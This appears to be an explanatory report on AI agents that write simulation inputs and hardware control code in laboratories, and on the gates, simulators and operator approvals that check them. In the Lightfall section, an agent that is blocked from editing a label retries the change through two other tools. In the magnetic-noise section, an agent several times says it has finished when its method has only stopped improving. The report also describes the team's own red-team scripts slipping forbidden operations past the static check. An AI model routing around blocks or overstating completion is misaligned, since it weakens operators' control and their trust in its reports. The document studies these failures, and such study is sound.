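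Finding this fault requires comparing each layer with the request. One of the system's input checks compares permeabilities, but it passes if at least one value in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested value. Taverniers and colleagues note that it does not verify that every layer has the right permeability.

Changing a simulation's numerical settings can also alter its results without making it fail a physics check. In another test, the team increased the initial time step from 1,000 to 1,000,000 seconds and switched off a feature that helps the solver converge. The run passed the physics checks, but its results differed from the original simulation's by up to 8.57%, above the 1% limit. The team could detect the difference only because they had the original to compare with.

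A comparison can be inconclusive even with a reference. The team reran an expert's GEOS file for a public CO₂ storage benchmark and compared the result with the published one from the same simulator. In one part of the rock, the amount of mobile CO₂ over time agreed to within 1.6%, but after 1,000 years dissolved CO₂ was more than twice the published value. Lie and colleagues cite an analysis of 18 teams' results from the same benchmark project, which found that unreported choices by the people who set up the simulations mattered at least as much as the documented ones.

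### Changing one setting instead of the whole file

During development, the Stanford system regenerated an entire input file to remove some warnings about events. This removed the warnings, but the new file lacked the event that drove the solver, like `solve` in the fragment above, so GEOS exited without taking any time steps. Similarly, the model in Song and colleagues' test deleted stress terms to stop an error.

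The team responded with *controlled local repair*. When a run fails, the system first looks for a fixed correction. If there is none, the model receives the request, the file and the error messages, and proposes an edit. For a file that the user supplied, the edit must follow strict rules:

- It must name the exact attribute or element to change.
- It may add an element only inside one that already exists.
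- It may delete an element only if nothing else in the file refers to it.

Fixed code applies the edit to a copy of the file and checks the structure, the physical limits and whether the required content is still there. If the copy fails, the system keeps the current file. It does not retry the same edit for the same error, and it passes the problem to a person when it reaches the limit on attempts.

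The rules are looser for files that the model generated. The model may return a revised file, which code rejects if it has lost a type of solver or initial condition, a required main section, or all its well regions. This list does not mention individual events, so if a revision lost only the `solve` event, the later checks on the run would have to catch it.

To test local repair, Taverniers and colleagues put three faults into working files. Two were broken references, to a well control and to the solver for the solid rock. The third was a missing table of flow properties whose values were in the request. Each fault stopped the simulation when repair was off. With repair on, the model corrected each one with a single edit, and the system accepted the results. After the solver reference was restored, pressure, stress and displacement matched the original simulation in all 495 comparisons.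 The system left two valid files unchanged.

The team chose these faults because the system already had ways to repair them, so the tests don't measure how often repair would succeed on other faults. All three also stopped the run and produced an error message, which a leaking seal or a wrong injection rate would not do.

### Rewriting the whole script in structural analysis

Lin, Hai and colleagues (2026) got good results in *CAX-Agent* by letting the model rewrite the whole script. Their system writes scripts for MAPDL, a program that calculates stresses, vibrations and temperatures in mechanical parts. It is designed to try fixed repairs first, then have the model rewrite the script, and finally ask a person for help. The experiment tested fixed repairs and rewriting separately.

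The four fixed repairs respond to common errors. For example, if the program cannot create a mesh, the code doubles the element size, and if the solver does not converge, the code divides the load into smaller steps. To rewrite a script, the model reads the error log and produces a new version. The system controls the number of attempts, so the model cannot stop after one failure or continue indefinitely.

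Lin and colleagues used 50 simple tasks, mostly on beams, plates and cylinders. They ran each task three times with each strategy, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the external model. A human rater, who did not know which strategy had produced a result, scored the output image from 0 to 4:

| Strategy | Maximum script runs | Runs that produced an image | Average score (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1 | 69.3% | 2.74 |
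| Fixed repairs | 2 | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| Rewriting by the model | 4 | 92.7% | 3.59 |

Rewriting produced the most images and the best scores. It also had twice as many attempts as the fixed repairs, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the model's diagnosis rather than the extra attempts. Scores with fixed repairs and with no repair did not differ statistically significantly.

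These completion rates are not comparable with the Stanford acceptance rates, because Lin and colleagues counted a run as complete if it produced at least one image. No code compared the stresses or loads with the request. One of the fixed repairs enlarges the mesh elements, which can let a calculation finish but usually makes it less accurate. A rewritten script could leave out something the user requested, as the regenerated GEOS file did, and the rater would have to notice the omission in the image.

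The two systems also use fixed code at different stages. CAX-Agent's four repairs patch a script after it has failed, while most of the Stanford rules build the input before the run. The weak results for the repairs are therefore little evidence against using rules to prepare the input.

### Problems that no rule covers

Each new kind of physics needs new rules and checks. For a storage site with three faults that can slip, the Stanford team added a procedure for setting the initial stresses, friction and flow along the faults. In the one run they report, the system went from a written request to an accepted result in 10.9 minutes without human help, and the stored CO₂ was within 0.4 kg of the requested 60 million kg. But none of the faults slipped or opened, so the run did not test the behaviour that makes such sites hard to simulate.

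Rules can help with other simulators too, but someone has to write them for each simulator. A separate test used OpenFOAM to simulate heat transfer between five connected regions, which required 56 files that were consistent with one another. The model produced no working case in five attempts, even when given a complete example for the same layout. When code built the missing files from templates, all five cases ran and passed the checks.

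Fixed checks also miss errors nobody anticipated. Taverniers and colleagues prepared 12 input files that each contradicted an explicit requirement in the request, choosing requirements that the existing checks did not cover. All 12 passed those checks. The team then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review these files along with 12 correct versions. It found all 12 contradictions but approved only one of the correct files and sent the other 11 to a person. The team had decided in advance that the reviewer must approve at least 11 of the 12 correct files, so they left the model's review out of the main system.

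Coding agents can reduce the work of writing new rules and checks. Claude Code and Codex helped develop those in the Stanford system, and the lead author reviewed them. Such code also needs testing. The team gave the physics checks 15 deliberately wrong values, and the checks caught all of them without flagging any correct ones. The team supplied the values directly, so this did not test whether the code reads values correctly from GEOS's output files.

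## Simulating every hardware operation in a trapped-ion laboratory

A wrong GEOS input file wastes a simulation, but a wrong script in a physics laboratory can damage the apparatus, so it has to be checked before it runs. In June 2026, Duanyang Wang and colleagues at Duke University and the University of Maryland described a system that lets an agent write its own control code for a trapped-ion experiment, in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*. The system uses Claude Opus 4.8. Before a script runs, the system simulates it and compares every hardware operation with fixed limits.

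### Two ions and the code that controls them

An ion is an electrically charged atom or molecule. The Duke apparatus uses oscillating electric fields to hold two ions in a vacuum. One is a calcium atom, and the other is a molecule of calcium, oxygen and hydrogen. The lasers act only on the calcium ion. Light at 397 nm cools the ion by slowing it, and also makes it glow so a detector can read its state. Light at 729 nm moves it between two energy levels that serve as a *qubit*, the basic unit of a quantum computer. The two ions share their motion, so cooling the calcium ion also cools the molecule.

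Each laser beam passes through a device that sets its frequency and intensity according to a radio signal. A script that makes the signal too strong could damage this device or others like it.

The laboratory uses ARTIQ, an open-source control system that physicists at the US standards institute NIST started, according to its developer M-Labs. Riesebos, Bondurant and colleagues (2022), in *Modular Software for Real-Time Quantum Control Systems*, counted more than 200 installed systems. An ARTIQ experiment is a Python program. Its time-critical functions, called *kernels*, run on a dedicated controller with nanosecond timing, and the rest runs on a computer. A kernel controls a laser by adding events to a timeline, such as "at 10 microseconds, switch on this output", and the controller carries out each event at its scheduled time. A simulator can produce the same list of events without any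 hardware.

### One script through the gate

The agent submits each script to a program called the safety filter and has no other connection to the control system. Take an invented script that fires eight short pulses of 729 nm light, each stronger than the last:

```
for i in range(8):
    laser729.set(frequency=200*MHz, amplitude=0.30 + 0.05*i)
    laser729.on()
    delay(10*us)
    laser729.off()
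```

The filter first runs a static check, which rejects scripts that contain forbidden commands, such as those that start other programs on the laboratory's computer. It also rejects scripts whose operations recognisably depend on a measurement, because the simulator cannot check those fully. The pulse script contains no forbidden commands and no operations that depend on a measurement.

The filter then runs the script in a simulator on a separate computer. Software models take the place of the laser controls and other devices, and the simulator records every operation the script would perform. This record is the *trace*. The filter compares each entry with the bounds that the operator has set for that particular device. Suppose the operator allows this laser's amplitude to range from 0 to 0.62. If we ignore the time needed to program the device, the amplitude settings in the trace are:

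| Time | Amplitude | Within 0 to 0.62? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 µs | 0.30 | Yes |
| 10 µs | 0.35 | Yes |
| 20 µs | 0.40 | Yes |
| 30 µs | 0.45 | Yes |
| 40 µs | 0.50 | Yes |
| 50 µs | 0.55 | Yes |
| 60 µs | 0.60 | Yes |
| 70 µs | 0.65 | No |

The last pulse is too strong, so the filter blocks the whole script and none of the pulses reach the ion. The number 0.65 does not appear in the code, so searching the text for large values would miss it. It appears in the trace because the simulator runs the loop.

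The agent can now shorten the loop to seven pulses and resubmit the script. This version stays within the bounds, so the filter issues an *authorisation token*, a permission that covers one tool call with exactly these contents. The control system runs the script and the token expires. If the agent changed the 7 back to an 8 after approval, the token would no longer match and the script could not run.

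Agents often repeat a measurement, so the filter also stores a fingerprint of each approved script. It gives an identical copy a new token without simulating it again. Tightening a bound does not invalidate earlier approvals, so the operator has to delete the affected ones by hand.

### How closely the simulator matches the hardware

The filter can only check what the simulator records. Riesebos and Brown (2022) describe the simulator in *Functional Simulation of Real-Time Quantum Control Software*. They wrote it before agents were in use, to test laboratory software. A *driver* is the code that translates a command such as "switch off" into low-level signals. The simulator replaces each driver with a simplified version that stores the new frequency, voltage or on/off state and its time on the timeline.

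Riesebos and Brown compared the simulator with real controllers on 14 common experiments, using the software of two trapped-ion systems. Kernels ran 6.9 times faster on average in the simulator than on the hardware, mainly because the simulator skips waiting times. Speeds ranged from 26.8 times faster for experiments with long waits to slightly slower for one with many operations in quick succession. With the better of two settings for each kind of experiment, the simulated timeline length was off by 2.1% on average.

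When a simulated driver had the wrong timing, it nearly always took less time than the real one. A real pulse could therefore last slightly longer than the trace shows, so an operator who limits a pulse's duration should leave some margin.

Unless the laboratory compiles the script first, the simulator also accepts some Python code that ARTIQ's compiler would reject. It also cannot reliably predict when a kernel will fall behind schedule. If a kernel schedules an event for a time that has already passed, the real controller stops with an error. A script can therefore pass every bound check and still fail halfway through.

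### What a person has to approve

If a script uses a device or command for which the operator has set no limits, the filter blocks the script and refers it to the operator, who can add limits or approve that particular call. The filter also refers a script to the operator if the simulation yields no verdict, for example because the simulation computer is unavailable.

Some actions always need a person's approval, even if the numbers look harmless. For example, switching off the electric field that holds the ions loses them all, and the laboratory has to load new ones. Calls to instruments outside ARTIQ, which the simulator does not model, also need approval. An operator can allow a call to run a set number of times and can withdraw that permission later. This saves time when the agent repeats an operation, but no simulation checks these calls. In a related experiment, described in *Large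 Language Model Steering of Acousto-Optic Tweezer Arrays*, Sheng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had a person authorise every signal sent to the hardware.

The agent is not allowed to operate two devices. One is a valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber to make the molecular ion. The simulator can track its controls, and the filter rejects any script that operates them. The other is the oven that supplies calcium atoms. Its power supply is not part of ARTIQ, so the oven never appears in a trace, and the team gave the agent no access to it.

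### Measurements with more than one possible outcome

Whenever a script takes a measurement, this system's simulator returns a made-up count of zero photons, as if the ion were dark. Suppose a script applies a weak pulse when the ion is dark and a strong pulse when it is bright. The simulated run contains only the weak pulse, so the filter never checks the strong pulse against its bound.

A second simulation with a bright ion would cover this script. But each additional measurement can double the number of paths through the program, so a script with n measurements, each with two possible results, can have up to 2^n paths. With twenty measurements, there can be up to 1,048,576 paths, and simulating them all at one second each would take about 12 days.

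If each result affects only the next pulse, two runs cover every possible pulse, one with the ion always dark and one with it always bright. All the paths can matter if an operation depends on the whole history, such as a pulse that the script applies only after bright, dark, bright. If a script repeats a step until the ion turns bright, the number of paths has no fixed limit.

The model checker in the lift example had to check only 16 cases because that program had two states. A script in a general-purpose language can carry much more information from one measurement to the next.

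Wang and colleagues therefore limit automatic approval to scripts whose hardware operations do not depend on measurements. The static check rejects scripts in which it detects such a dependence, but it cannot detect every case. The calibrations in their experiments have no such dependence. A typical scan measures the ion 100 times at each setting, but the script fixes all the pulses in advance, so it follows the same path whatever the results.

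The agent can still adapt between scripts by reading the results of one and writing another, which also goes through the gate. But it cannot get automatic approval for a script that reacts during the run, such as one that resets the qubit immediately after an unwanted result. The gate blocks these scripts even when they are safe, so the restriction causes false rejections by design.

### Five calibrations

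At Duke, the agent wrote the code for five calibration stages, each starting with a short request such as "Use the 729 nm laser to cool the ion's axial motion." The operators also supplied facts about the apparatus, including laser directions, beam power and size, the magnetic field and approximate frequencies.

| Stage | Purpose | Result | Operator advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppler cooling | Slow the ions | Good enough for the later stages | None |
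| Spectroscopy | Find the frequency that drives the qubit | Located and fitted the line | None |
| Sideband cooling | Remove most of the remaining motion | 0.20 and 0.45 quanta left on average in the two modes | Better measurements and a shorter sequence |
| Rabi flopping | Drive the qubit back and forth between its two states | 4.97 µs to switch state, with 97.5% contrast | None |
| Ramsey measurement | Measure how long the qubit keeps its phase | 904 ± 32 µs | None |

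A quantum is the smallest step by which the energy of the ions' motion can change, so both modes were close to their lowest possible energy.

The agent needed the most help with sideband cooling. Its early measurements of the remaining motion were noisy, so operators advised it to scan across each resonance and fit a curve instead of reading single points, to repeat each measurement more times, and to accept a fit only if it met a statistical standard. Its first cooling sequence took about 80 milliseconds. When the operators asked for a faster one, the agent switched from alternating laser pulses to continuous cooling, which reached a similar result in 19 milliseconds.

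These results show that the agent can write working code for real hardware under the gate. Wang and colleagues have not yet run their planned comparison with the laboratory's hand-written software, so it is unknown whether the agent's calibrations are as good. The evidence also comes from only one apparatus and one model.

### Magnetic noise from the power line

The agent needed much more advice for a second task, which was to cancel the magnetic field from mains electricity by sending an opposing current through a coil. This field alternates 60 times a second in the United States and disturbs the qubit. The agent measured the disturbance with ARTIQ and controlled the coil through a separate signal generator. It needed tokens from the operators to control the generator.

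The disturbance contains 60 Hz and its multiples. The agent first tried to cancel them all by adjusting the strength and delay of the whole signal. This helped but soon reached a limit, because the coil and its amplifier shift each frequency by a different amount.

A single delay is not enough because a delay of t seconds shifts a component of frequency f by 360 × f × t degrees, and the shifts needed may not be proportional to frequency. Suppose, as an invented example, that the correction has to shift the 60 Hz component by 20 degrees, which takes a delay of 0.93 milliseconds, and the 180 Hz component by 30 degrees, which takes 0.46 milliseconds. With the 0.93 millisecond delay, the 60 Hz component cancels, but the 180 Hz component shifts by 60 degrees instead of 30, and about half of it remains. The eventual solution was to measure and correct each frequency separately.

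The team then measured how long the qubit kept its phase, with the coil signal on and off. They also compared measurements taken at random times with measurements that always started at the same point in the mains cycle:

| Coil signal | Random start times | Same point in the mains cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Off | First collapse near 180 µs | 1,497 ± 79 µs |
| On | 1,483 ± 73 µs | 1,436 ± 75 µs |

Starting at the same point in the cycle avoids most of the problem because the disturbance is then the same each time. The coil achieved the same result at random start times, which is good evidence that it cancelled the field. The improvement from 180 to 1,483 microseconds is about eightfold, but the two figures measure slightly different things because the signal without cancellation collapsed and then partly recovered, so 180 microseconds is not a true coherence time.

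The operators intervened repeatedly during this work. They told the agent which quantity to optimise, corrected its description of the phase of the coil signal, and pointed out faulty fits that would have made the coherence time look too long. The agent also said several times that it had finished when its current method had only stopped improving.

Wang and colleagues later gave the same model four of these problems as separate questions, and it answered all four correctly. They conclude that it had the knowledge but did not recognise when to change its approach, perhaps because the long record of earlier attempts led it to continue as before. The test supports this explanation only weakly, because a well-posed question already identifies where the problem lies. As the team acknowledges, finding the problem was the part the agent had failed to do. They plan to add a supervising agent that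 tracks the goal but does none of the detailed work. Scripts from the agents it supervises would still have to pass the same check.

### The team attacks its own gate

The gate is meant to stop honest mistakes, including those an agent makes after reading misleading text in a log. To find its limits, Wang and colleagues also tested it against scripts written to get around it. They ran this test in Maryland, where the system controls a separate experiment designed for ytterbium ions. The control hardware was live, but there were no ion signals.

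The test used 1,932 scripts, some written by a language model and some by people, each with a prediction of how the filter would respond. About 250 more tests checked the filter's internal functions, such as token handling.

The filter approved all 631 realistic calibrations among the scripts. If these were a random sample of the scripts an agent submits, the false rejection rate would be below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. But the team designed the filter for this kind of calibration, so the result is weak evidence of how it would treat experiments that react to measurements during a run.

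The filter also rejected every intended action beyond a configured limit, whether the script set the value directly, gave it in the device's own units, stored it in a recorded sequence of pulses or built it up over a loop. In the other tests, the team could not reuse a token, apply it to a different call or transfer an approval to a modified script. They also could not forge or erase the log of the filter's decisions.

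In QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, the Maryland laboratory reports that the filter correctly blocked every unsafe or disallowed request. That is true only of requests within the filter's intended scope, because some scripts did get forbidden operations past it. Three gaps remain:

- The static check is incomplete, because no list of forbidden commands can cover everything that a general-purpose language can express.
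- The device models are incomplete, so for some advanced features the trace can differ from what the hardware does.
- One software path can run a submitted file outside the review process. The team has left it open for efficiency and plans to close it.

Other limits are the operator's responsibility, because the filter cannot enforce a bound that nobody has set. Bounds on single devices may not be enough. For example, two laser channels might each stay below their own limit while their combined power is too high for the part they share, so the operator has to add a separate limit for the total. The team's account of undeclared devices is inconsistent. In the design description, the filter blocks them and refers the script to a person, but the table of test results lists undeclared channels as outside the filter's scope. Operators should therefore declare every channel.

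Wang and colleagues plan to strengthen the static check by replacing its list of forbidden commands with a list of permitted ones. In their data, every script that evaded the check used some construct that none of the 631 legitimate calibrations contained, so such a list would have separated the two groups. It would also block legitimate scripts that use constructs not on the list. A chemistry laboratory described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) already keeps a list of approved measurement methods, and its agent cannot bypass the services that authorise each action.

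The same team built the gate and attacked it, so independent attackers might find other gaps. The number of test scripts that got through is also not a useful estimate of the false acceptance rate in normal work, because the team wrote many of them to find weaknesses. Wang and colleagues plan a long unattended run to measure how often an agent produces such code on its own.

### Safe scripts and wrong conclusions

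The gate protects the hardware but does not check whether an experiment makes sense. The agent's noisy cooling measurements and its attempts to cancel the magnetic field with a single delay were safe for the equipment, so the gate did not stop them. Wang and colleagues rely on the agent to notice such errors from its results, but it often needed advice in those cases.

Even a well-chosen measurement can lead to a wrong conclusion. *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that measured electronic devices made from a few layers of carbon atoms to find out how the layers were stacked. With access to the laboratory's collected procedures and references, the agent matched an expert's sealed conclusions on both devices tested. When the researchers removed everything except the software tools, Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong stacking order for one of these devices, partly because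 it started from a false assumption about the material. The expert still rated its choice of measurements highly, so a gate that checked only those measurements would not have caught the error.

*Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues, 2026) describes similar difficulties with a diamond sensor. Fixed code checked the agent's requests and controlled the hardware. The agent's notes included a warning that a successful curve fit does not prove a signal is real. The agent applied this warning too broadly and set the microwave frequency from the lowest data point instead of from a fit. This can leave a small calibration error, and the agent did not identify that such an error was affecting its later results until a person advised it.

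The researchers then gave three models the records from that experiment and tested whether they would suspect the calibration. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 55 correct answers in 100 attempts. In another test, the models had to decide whether a measurement contained a resonance, the change in brightness that appears when the microwave frequency matches the sensor. At the highest reasoning setting, and given only the data and the pulse sequence, GPT-5.5 reported a resonance in 53% of the measurements that had none, GPT-5.6 Sol in 45%, and GPT-5.4 in 17%. When the researchers required the models to calculate the expected signal before deciding, the rate was at most 3.7% for every model and reasoning setting.

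## Operator approval of generated scripts at a particle accelerator

The trapped-ion gate approves a script automatically once a simulation shows that every operation stays within its bounds. At the Advanced Light Source (ALS), a particle accelerator at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, a person approves the script. The ALS supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations (*beamlines*). A wrong magnet setting can lose the particle beam for all of them at once, and any interruption typically leads to at least half an hour of lost time.

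Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2026) describe the ALS's agent, the Accelerator Assistant, in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*. They first presented the agent in September 2025. Users type a request in ordinary language, and the agent finds the relevant data, writes Python scripts and runs them, on the live accelerator if necessary.

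### One request, from plan to plot

The published example concerns *insertion devices*, which are rows of magnets that make the particle beam emit light. Changing the gap between the rows changes the light and can also disturb the beam. The user wanted to know whether the beam's vertical size depends on whether the gap is opening or closing, an effect called *hysteresis*. The user asked the agent to look up each device's smallest and largest gap over the last three days, then move the device from the largest gap to the smallest and back, sampling the range at 30 points. At each point the script had to wait five seconds and measure the beam size five times.

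The agent first condenses the request into a task description and decides which of its tools the task needs. It then drafts a complete plan before running anything. Each step lists the results it needs from earlier steps, so the gap scan depends on the step that looks up the gap limits.

A small language model converts "last three days" into exact dates. The agent then looks for the right control variables. The ALS has more than 230,000 of them, but the agent searches a curated list of about 10,000 important ones, sorted by system and device type. It can browse this list only through a few fixed commands. Once it has the names and dates, it retrieves the old gap readings from the archive.

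The agent then writes and runs three scripts:

| Script | Mode | Operator's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest and largest gap of each device | Read-only | Optional |
| Move the gaps and measure the beam | Write-enabled | Required |
| Plot beam size against gap | Read-only | Optional |

For each script, the language model writes a plan, then a schema for the results, and then the code. The code goes through a static check and normally runs in a *container*, an isolated environment with its own permissions. Read-only scripts can analyse and plot data but cannot change the machine. Write-enabled scripts can change settings, but by default an operator has to approve them first. The ALS requires this approval for everything that writes to the control system.

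The scan ran on the live accelerator and took about an hour. As the team expected, the plots showed no significant hysteresis.

### One task and an estimated baseline

Hellert and colleagues report that the agent cut preparation from several hours to a few minutes, which they call a reduction of two orders of magnitude. The several hours are their estimate of how long an expert would need to write and debug the scripts, and nobody timed an expert on the same task. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025), which describes the underlying software, puts the manual work at "a couple of hours", which would make the reduction smaller. The measurement itself takes as long as before. For a job with one hour of measurement, cutting preparation from five hours to three minutes would reduce the total from six hours to about one, roughly a sixfold reduction.

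They report only this task in detail. They do not say how many attempts were made, how many scripts operators corrected or rejected, or which model wrote the scan. They measured no failure rate, so the rates at which ALS operators approve faulty scripts and reject correct ones are unknown.

The team tested its search for control variables separately in *From Natural Language to Control Signals* (Hellert, Agladze and colleagues, 2025), using 104 questions developed with 15 accelerator physicists. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the search was right 93% of the time on average. An earlier version had searched the control system's own database, where 40 years of changes have left inconsistent names and outdated descriptions. That version's answers were often reasonable, but each question cost about a dollar and took 10 to 20 seconds.

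The search can return only names from the list, so it cannot invent a variable, but it can still return the wrong one. A real but wrong name is more dangerous than an invented one, because the script may move another device instead of stopping with an error. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of searches in a request. If three searches are each independently right 93% of the time, all three are right only about 80% of the time.

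### What an operator can see in a script

When approval is on, the software pauses before it changes anything and shows the operator the plan or the code. The operator can approve, edit or reject it. The plan is easier to judge than the code because it shows whether the agent has interpreted the request correctly. An operator would quickly notice a plan that scans the wrong kind of device or leaves out the return scan.

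Mistakes in the code can be much harder to see. This invented script carries out the scan for one device:

```
gap_min, gap_max = 14.0, 38.0        # mm, from the archive
closing = linspace(gap_max, gap_min, 30)
opening = linspace(gap_min, gap_max, 30)

for gap in [*closing, *opening]:
    write("ID7:gap_setpoint", gap)
    sleep(5)
    for i in range(5):
        record(gap, read("BL31:beam_height"))
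        sleep(0.2)
```

An operator can confirm in a minute that the script writes to only one variable, stays between 14 and 38 mm, uses 30 points and waits five seconds, as requested. But suppose the gap is at 14 mm when the script starts and moves at 1 mm per second. The first command sends it to 38 mm, which takes 24 seconds. After five seconds the gap has reached only 19 mm, and the script records the beam size there as the value for 38 mm. The next two points are also wrong, and then the gap catches up. On the way back the gap keeps pace, so the two halves of the plot can disagree at large gaps, which would look like the hysteresis the user was testing for.

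This is the same fault as in the script that waited half a second for the gripper. A better version would read the actual gap and wait until it matched the commanded one. To notice the problem, the operator has to know where the device is and how fast it moves, which the code doesn't show.

The script also leaves the gap at 38 mm instead of returning it to 14 mm, which could disrupt a beamline that was using the light. Every command is again within limits, and the operator has to notice that a line is missing.

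Real variable names are often less descriptive than the ones in this example. At a free-electron laser in Santa Barbara, which Hellert and colleagues also studied, the terminal voltage setting is called TMVST. An operator who doesn't know the name has to look it up or trust the agent's search.

Some approval prompts do not show the code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that work with computer files. In 31 of them, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing only the command that starts a script and not what the script would do. The ALS software avoids this problem by showing the code. However, Hellert and colleagues do not describe running the code in a simulation first, as the trapped-ion laboratory does.

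### How often reviewers miss a bad action

These accounts give no figure for how well accelerator operators review scripts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which participants who had to approve each of an agent's actions accepted 96 of the 238 that overreached (40.3%). The participants were not trained operators with a machine to protect, so the rate may be far lower in a control room.

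The share of approved scripts that are wrong depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose an operator approves every correct script and 40% of the wrong ones. By the formula given earlier, about 15% of the approved scripts are wrong if the agent is right 70% of the time, and about 2% if it is right 95% of the time.

The experiment did not test whether people become less careful as requests accumulate, but the reading time required would put pressure on them to do so. If a careful reading takes ten minutes, six scripts a day take an hour, and fifty take more than eight hours. An agent that prepares a script in a few minutes can easily produce more than one person can read carefully.

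Some evidence of how people respond to approval prompts comes from software work. In 80 of the 290 reports about file agents, users had let the agent act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes this to the hundreds of prompts per session they would otherwise have had to answer. Because these are reports of problems, they do not show how common the behavior is. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence that the scripts were good.

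Osprey, the software the Accelerator Assistant is built on, lets users change the approval settings during a session by typing a short command. This is convenient for harmless analysis, but a facility that relies on approval has to control who can relax the settings.

A facility could measure how well its operators catch errors in generated scripts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. At an accelerator, scripts with planted errors would have to be blocked from reaching the machine, even after approval. The test also needs a fair number of planted errors, because an operator who catches all of 20 could still be missing up to 14% of such errors, at 95% confidence.

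The same paper recommends choosing a reviewer who does not benefit from approving the output. A physicist waiting for a plot knows which scan is right but also has a reason to approve it quickly. For risky scans, a facility could have the physicist check the plan and a second operator check the code.

### Fermilab: suggestions that people test

Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, takes a more cautious position. In the March 2026 memo *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex*, Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues set out what their control system needs before staff can use machine learning routinely. They want people to treat everything a language model produces as a suggestion that needs human oversight and testing. Generated code should go under version control and through peer review. They prefer using language models to support daily work over using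 them as autonomous agents.

The memo states requirements and does not report results from an agent. Much of Fermilab's control system is already automated, but many higher-level tasks are not. On a scale from 0 (remote control) to 4 (minimal human involvement), most existing automation is at level 1 or below. Level 1 includes fixed scripts for scanning the beam. Scans that optimise settings as they run are at level 2, and most are still in development under expert supervision.

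Testing could catch the fault in the gap script that reading is likely to miss, if someone runs the script on a device that starts far from the script's first position. But peer review and testing take time, so they suit code that many people will reuse, whereas the ALS built its agent partly for experiments too rare to justify a dedicated program. Fermilab's plans could bring some of the benefit to rare scans too. Miceli and colleagues want a general scanning tool that saves the machine's settings before a scan and restores them afterwards. If an agent used such a tool, the tool would restore the gap even if the agent's script omitted that step.

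### Lightfall: separate protection against unsafe commands

An agent has more freedom at one of the ALS's beamlines. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a control program in which the agent uses the same interface as people. It can find the same devices and start the same scans, within the logged-in user's permissions. The agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

On 19 May 2026, a scientist asked the agent to measure the current from a detector while moving two motors, each over the range 0 to 5. The agent passed the detector, motors and ranges to an existing program for adaptive experiments instead of writing a scan script. The program first measures ten scattered points, then chooses each new point where its predictions are least certain. The agent also recorded its commands in the logbook.

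The agent must get the operator's approval before moving a motor farther than a set distance or taking a drastic step such as aborting and resetting a scan. Pandolfi and colleagues rely on device controllers and independent safety systems, rather than these prompts, to protect equipment and people. The controllers enforce limits on movement, and the safety systems cover radiation and access. These interlocks block unsafe commands from the agent, other programs or people, including the operator, and they still work when the operator is tired.

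Interlocks do not detect a safe command sent to the wrong device. In a session on 4 May, a scientist asked the agent to build a control panel for moving samples. The agent matched the scientist's names for the motors to devices in the system and flagged one match as doubtful. That match was wrong, and so was another that the agent did not flag. The scientist corrected both. If the second error had remained, a control on the panel would have moved the wrong motor, quite possibly within that motor's limits.

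An agent may also keep trying after a refusal. Later in that session, a protective check blocked the agent from editing a label. The agent tried to make the same change with two other tools, and it stopped to ask the user only after the checks blocked those too. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths when they are denied permission. An approval step therefore has to cover every route to a device, including those nobody expects the agent to use.

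Lightfall has been in testing since early 2026 and is not yet in full production. Pandolfi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no policy for when the agent may act unattended that has been tested against deliberately misleading prompts. Another reason for the lighter approval is that a bad motor move at a beamline mostly affects one experiment, while a bad magnet setting in the accelerator can stop them all.

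### Later use at other accelerators

According to Berkeley Lab, other accelerators, fusion facilities and observatories are now adopting Osprey. In a July talk, *Osprey*, Hellert (2026) still described deployment at working facilities as challenging because the operational risk is high and developers have few chances to work on production machines.

Most of the agent's work at the Advanced Photon Source in Illinois is read-only or diagnostic, according to *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026). In one case, the agent triggered a fast recording of the magnets' power supplies to find out why the beam was moving 60 times a second. It found one supply with a much stronger 60 Hz signal than the others, and staff have scheduled that supply for inspection.

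When the agent writes to the control system, software checks each command against a list of permitted variables and their limits. For now, the agent changes settings only during well-defined measurements, such as measuring beam quality in the injector. It chooses the configuration and starts an existing scan routine, so an operator has a few settings to check instead of a new program. Osprey can also let the agent write its own control logic, but Du and colleagues consider an existing, validated routine more robust.

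Du and colleagues also describe two problems that approving scripts one at a time cannot solve. The first is that Osprey does not yet coordinate agents that try to use the same part of the accelerator. Two operators could each approve a sensible scan, and the scans could ruin each other's measurements. They say this has not been a practical limitation so far, because so few tasks have write access.

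An approval step can also disappear when a facility combines software from different sources. One of the programs that connect agents to beamline hardware carries out commands immediately and leaves approval to the agent software. If a laboratory connects an agent that has no approval step, its commands will run on the hardware without anyone reviewing them.

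## Laboratories that accept structured requests instead of scripts

A laboratory can avoid checking scripts by having the agent fill in a form instead. The agent enters what to test, and software checks the entries against a schema. Code that people have written and tested then turns the request into machine actions. The carbon-storage system applied a similar schema check to its simulator files, but in a laboratory the resulting actions move real liquids and samples.

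### One request and its schema

Suppose an agent wants to find out how much ribose, a sugar, helps a reaction produce the most protein. It submits this invented request, with volumes in nanolitres:

```
{
  "question": "How much ribose gives the most protein?",
  "mixtures": [
    {"ribose_nl": 400,  "glucose_nl": 300, "replicates": 4},
    {"ribose_nl": 8000, "glucose_nl": 300, "replicates": 4}
  ]
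}
```

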